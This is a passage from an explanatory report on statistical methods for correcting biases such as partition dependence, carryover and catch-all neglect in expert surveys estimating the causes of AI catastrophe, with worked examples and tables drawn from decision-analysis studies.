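Estimating λ this way requires a large sample. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points and each group has 40 people, the 95% margin of error on the six-point gap is about nine points, so λ could be anything from 0 to nearly 1. To estimate λ to within 0.2, the researchers would need about 350 people in each group, but the 2020 survey of AI researchers had 75 respondents in total.

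Misuse gives a better estimate of λ from the same two lists, because its equal share rises from 25% when it is one line to 70% when it is split into seven. If people give misuse 25% on the short list and a combined 43% on the long one, λ is 18/45, which is again 0.4. The margin of error falls to about 0.2 with only 40 people in each group. If λ is between 0.2 and 0.6, the 28% for "other" implies a belief of between 29% and 33%, ignoring the sampling error in the 28% itself.

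But listing seven kinds of misuse may also remind people of dangers they had forgotten. Some of the 18-point rise would then come from better recall, and the estimate of λ would be too high.

λ also varies from group to group. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* found that the bias falls as people know more about a subject, so a value estimated from students shouldn't be used to correct specialists. It may not even be the same for two lists given to the same kind of people, as Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, found by reanalyzing answers about coin tosses.

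In the original experiment, the economist Daniel Benjamin and his colleagues asked 308 students at Berkeley how likely each number of heads was in ten tosses of a fair coin. One list had a line for each number from 0 to 10, and other lists grouped some of the numbers together. The students also gave probabilities for a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether there would be exactly five heads.

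Suleymanov assumes that people want to report something close to their beliefs but also prefer to stay noncommittal. This leads to a formula with an exponent k in place of a weighted average:

reported share of a category = beliefᵏ / (sum of beliefᵏ over all the categories).

When k is 1, people report exactly what they believe, and when it is 0, they give every category an equal share. When k is above 1, they exaggerate the differences between categories. The table shows the best-fitting values of k and the share each implies for exactly five heads. The true probability is about 25%.

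| List | Best-fitting k | Implied share for five heads |
|---|---|---|
| 11 lines, one for each number of heads | 0.82 | 22% |
| 5 lines (0–3, 4, 5, 6, 7–10) | 2.17 | 31% |
| 3 lines (0–4, 5, 6–10) | 0.05 | 33% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.70 | 31% |

The students gave each line about a third on the three-line list but moved away from equal shares on the five-line list. An analyst who estimated k from one of these lists and used it to correct the other would have made the answers worse. In an earlier version with people in a Pittsburgh food court, the overall k was 0.23, compared with 0.69 for the students.

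Suleymanov then tried to recover the students' beliefs without using the true probabilities. The answers to the 11 yes-or-no questions needn't add up to 100%, but the underlying beliefs should. The recovered beliefs added up to 100% only when k was about 0.70. These beliefs fitted the answers on the other lists better than the true probabilities did, with a new k for each list. On the 11-line list, the typical error fell from 3.1 percentage points to 1.4.

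That is good evidence that the procedure found something real about what the students believed. Some of those beliefs were wrong, because the students overestimated the chances of five heads and of the most extreme results. Correcting for the list did not fix those mistakes, and it would not fix an AI expert's mistaken belief that unlisted causes are rare.

### Questions that let the pull cancel out

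Researchers can also correct the answers without estimating λ. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* bases a correction on a property called interior additivity. In a linear model, the pull toward equal shares adds the same amount to every yes-or-no answer, so subtracting one answer from another cancels it.

Suppose an expert with a λ of 0.4 believes there is a 50% chance of loss of control, a 30% chance of misuse and a 20% chance of anything else. In a yes-or-no question, each answer's equal share is 50%, so the expert reports 20% (0.4 times 50%) plus 0.6 times the belief.

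| Question: would the cause be... | Belief | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control? | 50% | 50% |
| Misuse? | 30% | 38% |
| Anything else? | 20% | 32% |
| Loss of control or misuse? | 80% | 68% |
| Loss of control or anything else? | 70% | 62% |
| Misuse or anything else? | 50% | 50% |

The first three answers add up to 120%. Scaling them to 100% gives 42%, 32% and 27%, which is still too even. The combined questions are more useful. Adding misuse raises the answer by 18 points, whether it is added to loss of control (from 50% to 68%) or to "anything else". Likewise, loss of control always adds 30 points and "anything else" always adds 12. Scaling 30, 18 and 12 to 100% gives back 50%, 30% and 20%.

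The answers to these questions also test the model. If misuse added 18 points to one answer and 5 to another, the pull would differ between them and the correction would be unreliable. The paper reports preliminary evidence that its method reduces partition dependence. The method was designed for quantities such as a price or a temperature, where every range has clear limits. Nobody appears to have tried it with a vague category like "anything else".

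An expert who answers six related questions in a row will probably remember some of the earlier answers. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) adds this "carryover" to the model. According to a project report on Grantome, a website about research grants, people may carry over an earlier answer by giving a number close to their last one, or by calculating a new answer from earlier ones using the laws of probability.

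To see how the first form works, suppose an expert puts a weight of 0.5 on the actual belief, 0.2 on an even split and 0.3 on the previous answer. If the expert believes that the chance of "anything else" is 20% and has just answered 60% to another question, the reported figure is

0.5 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.3 × 60% = 38%.

If the previous answer was 10%, the same expert reports 23%. With enough questions in different combinations, an analyst can estimate the weights and the beliefs together by choosing the values that best fit all the answers.

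The second form of carryover makes consistency a weaker sign of quality. Surveys usually put "other" last, so an expert who has already assigned 80% to named scenarios may just subtract that from 100% and write 20%, without thinking about unlisted causes. The probabilities then sum to 100%, but the figure for "other" adds no information. Survey designers could ask half of the respondents about "other" first to see how much the answer depends on question order.

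Prava and colleagues applied their model to two data sets and found that the amount of bias depended on the order of the questions and whether they appeared on the same page. According to the project report, better order and layout reduced the two biases but did not remove them, and most people showed both. The researchers therefore recommend using the statistical correction in addition to careful design.

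### Asking for the total and the parts

A simpler check is to ask each expert for the total probability of a catastrophe and, separately, the probability of each cause, including "anything else". Unlike subtracting medians, this compares numbers from the same person. The expert then sees any mismatch and decides which numbers to change.

For instance, an expert might put the total at 10% but give loss of control 5%, misuse 3%, war 2% and anything else 3%, which add up to 13%. If the categories don't overlap, at least one of these five numbers is wrong. An analyst can reconcile them by formula, using the smallest changes in the least-squares sense. This raises the total by 0.6 points, to 10.6%, and lowers each of the four categories by 0.6 points.

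That solution treats every number as equally doubtful. It cuts "anything else" from 3% to 2.4%, even though people already tend to give this category too little. Asking the expert why the numbers don't match would be better. The expert might have thought of a new danger while going through the causes, in which case the total should rise to 13%. Or the expert might have rated each cause too high because the question was only about that cause.

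Whether to trust the parts over the total depends partly on how the errors in the parts are related. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a formula for how random error in the parts affects the combined estimate. In the simplest case, four parts with independent errors of about 2 points each add up to a total with an error of about 4 points. If the same mood shifts all four in the same direction, the error is about 8 points, and a direct estimate of the total may well be better.

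The best-known experiments on this question broke estimates into quantities to multiply, not causes to add. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994), 280 people estimated ten quantities. Some answered directly, and others estimated the parts, which the researchers then combined. The table shows the average error for seven of the quantities as a factor, so an answer of half or twice the true value has an error of 2.

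| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in the US per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Estimating from parts improved the estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, though two of those gains could easily be due to chance. It made the estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain for the large quantities as about 20-fold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing one by the other gives a typical gain of three- or fourfold.

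The estimate of Argentine immigrants went wrong because people were as unsure about each part as about the answer, and their errors did not cancel. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* also warns that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to errors in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. Carlsmith's chain of six premises has the same weakness.

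MacGregor and Armstrong advise analysts to first find out how much people's direct answers to a question differ, and to break the question into parts only if they differ widely. They mention that very small quantities, such as the chance of dying from botulism, might also count as extreme, but the extreme quantities they tested were all large. Breaking up the question might therefore help with an extinction risk that some people put at one in a million and others at one in a hundred. There is less reason to expect it to help when everyone's direct answer is between 5% and 20%.

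### Asking for a range instead of a number

An expert who can't say whether "other" deserves 10% or 40% could give that range, which would show uncertainty that a single figure of 25% hides. But people's ranges have their own biases, including one that affects events they have never seen.

Smithson, Bartos and Takemura (1999), in *Human Judgment under Sample Space Ignorance*, tested this with bags of marbles of unknown colors and compared people's ranges with a rule from the statistician Peter Walley. If an event has happened n times in N trials, its probability lies between

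n/(N + s) and (n + s)/(N + s),

where s is a number, usually 1 or 2, that sets how cautious to be. After eight marbles, two of them red, and with s at 2, the chance that the next marble is red is between 20% and 40%. The chance that it is orange, a color that hasn't appeared, is between 0% and 20%. Both ranges are 20 points wide, because under the rule the width depends only on s and the number of trials.

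People gave narrower ranges for the colors they hadn't seen. The ranges averaged 56 points for red and 44 for orange among Australian students, and 38 for red and 32 for "any new color" among Japanese students. Two further studies, one using a game about fishing for microorganisms, found smaller gaps in the same direction.

Smithson and colleagues compare this to the neglect of catch-all categories in fault trees, since people seem too sure about what they haven't observed. The resemblance is only partial. About four in five of the Japanese students set their lower bound for the chance of a new color above zero, which partly explains why their ranges were narrower. Their ranges were also much wider than Walley's rule recommends.

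The list also affects estimates given as ranges. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (2009) found that both the low and high ends depend on how a question divides the possibilities. However, when the wording suggested one division and the correct answer required another, some people widened their range enough to include the probabilities implied by both. This gives ranges a modest advantage over a single number, which can only match one of those probabilities or fall between them.

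Experts' ranges are usually too narrow. According to the project report on Grantome, a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time may contain it only half the time. The project's researchers asked experts some questions with known answers, measured how much wider their ranges had to be to contain the answer 90% of the time, and applied the same adjustment to the other questions. This worked on estimates of how well buildings hold heat. Analysts could calibrate AI experts on short-term questions, but experts' errors on those questions may not match their errors on catastrophes.

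### Counting kinds of incident that happened only once

In three marble studies, some people saw a sample of only red and blue marbles, while others saw a sample with many colors. The second group had good reason to expect more new colors, but both groups gave new colors about the same probability. People apparently ignored the variety in the sample, which was their best clue to how many colors they hadn't seen.

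The Good–Turing estimate uses that clue. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It takes the number of types that have appeared exactly once and divides by the total number of observations:

chance that the next observation is a new type ≈ (types seen once) / (total observations).

If a company has recorded 200 incidents with its AI systems, and 12 of them are each the only one of their type, the chance that the next incident is of a new type is about 12/200, or 6%.

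This works because each incident in the record can be treated as if it were the next one and compared with the other 199. For 188 of the incidents, the others include at least one of the same type. The remaining 12 are one-offs, and each would have surprised someone who knew only about the other 199. The chance that the next incident is of a type new to the company should therefore be about 12 in 200.

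Walley's rule gives a much lower figure. With 200 incidents and s set to 2, the probability of any new type is at most 2/202, or about 1%. The limit is the same whether the 200 incidents were all alike or included 12 one-offs, because the rule doesn't account for variety, which people in the marble studies also overlooked. For a varied record, the Good–Turing figure is more believable.

The 6% is a rough figure. With only 12 one-off incidents, the true chance could easily be 3% or 9%. The estimate also depends on how finely the company sorts its incidents, so analysts should settle on the types before they count. The estimate falls to 2% if they decide that eight of the one-offs are variants of more common failures, and rises to 20% if they split broad types until 40 incidents are one-offs.

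The estimate assumes that the next incident comes from the same mix as the earlier ones, but a new model with new abilities can suddenly change that mix. Public collections of AI incidents also rely heavily on news reports. A strange failure makes the news the first time, but the fiftieth case of a chatbot inventing a court ruling may not. Common types then look rarer than they are, and the share of one-off incidents is too high.

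Catastrophes pose a more basic problem, because an incident record contains only the failures that people survived and reported, most of them small. The 6% is the chance that the next ordinary incident will be new to the company, not the chance that a catastrophe would come from an unlisted cause. Adding a million familiar chatbot errors to the record would push the estimate close to zero, but they wouldn't show how an AI system might seize a power grid.

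Using a record of disasters instead solves that problem but leaves too few cases. AI has had no catastrophes, and commercial reactors have had so few core melts that the estimate depends on how we group them. If we treat the three melts as three different types, each occurred once, and the estimate is 3/3, or 100%. If we count Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as a single type, operator error, it falls to 1/3.

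### What each method needs, corrects and misses

Researchers can use some of these methods on a finished survey if it asked the right questions, but others need a new group of respondents. The table compares how each method would apply to a breakdown of AI risk.

| Method | What it needs | What it can correct | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing several lists | Randomly assigned groups with a shared core of scenarios | Nothing by itself, but it exposes answers that depend on the list | Which list is closest to the truth |
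| Estimating λ from two lists | Large groups, or a scenario that is one line on one list and several on the other | The pull toward equal shares | Forgotten causes, and a λ that changes between lists |
| Subtracting yes-or-no answers | Several overlapping questions for each expert | The pull toward equal shares, without estimating λ | Carryover from earlier answers, unless the model includes it |
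| Comparing the total with the parts | Both kinds of estimate from the same person | Contradictions between them | Errors that affect the total and the parts equally |
| Asking for ranges | A low and a high figure, and calibration questions with known answers | False precision | Dependence on the list, and too much certainty about unseen events |
| Good–Turing estimate | A long record, sorted into types that analysts fixed in advance | Neglect of new types among ordinary incidents | Catastrophes, and any change in the mix of incidents |
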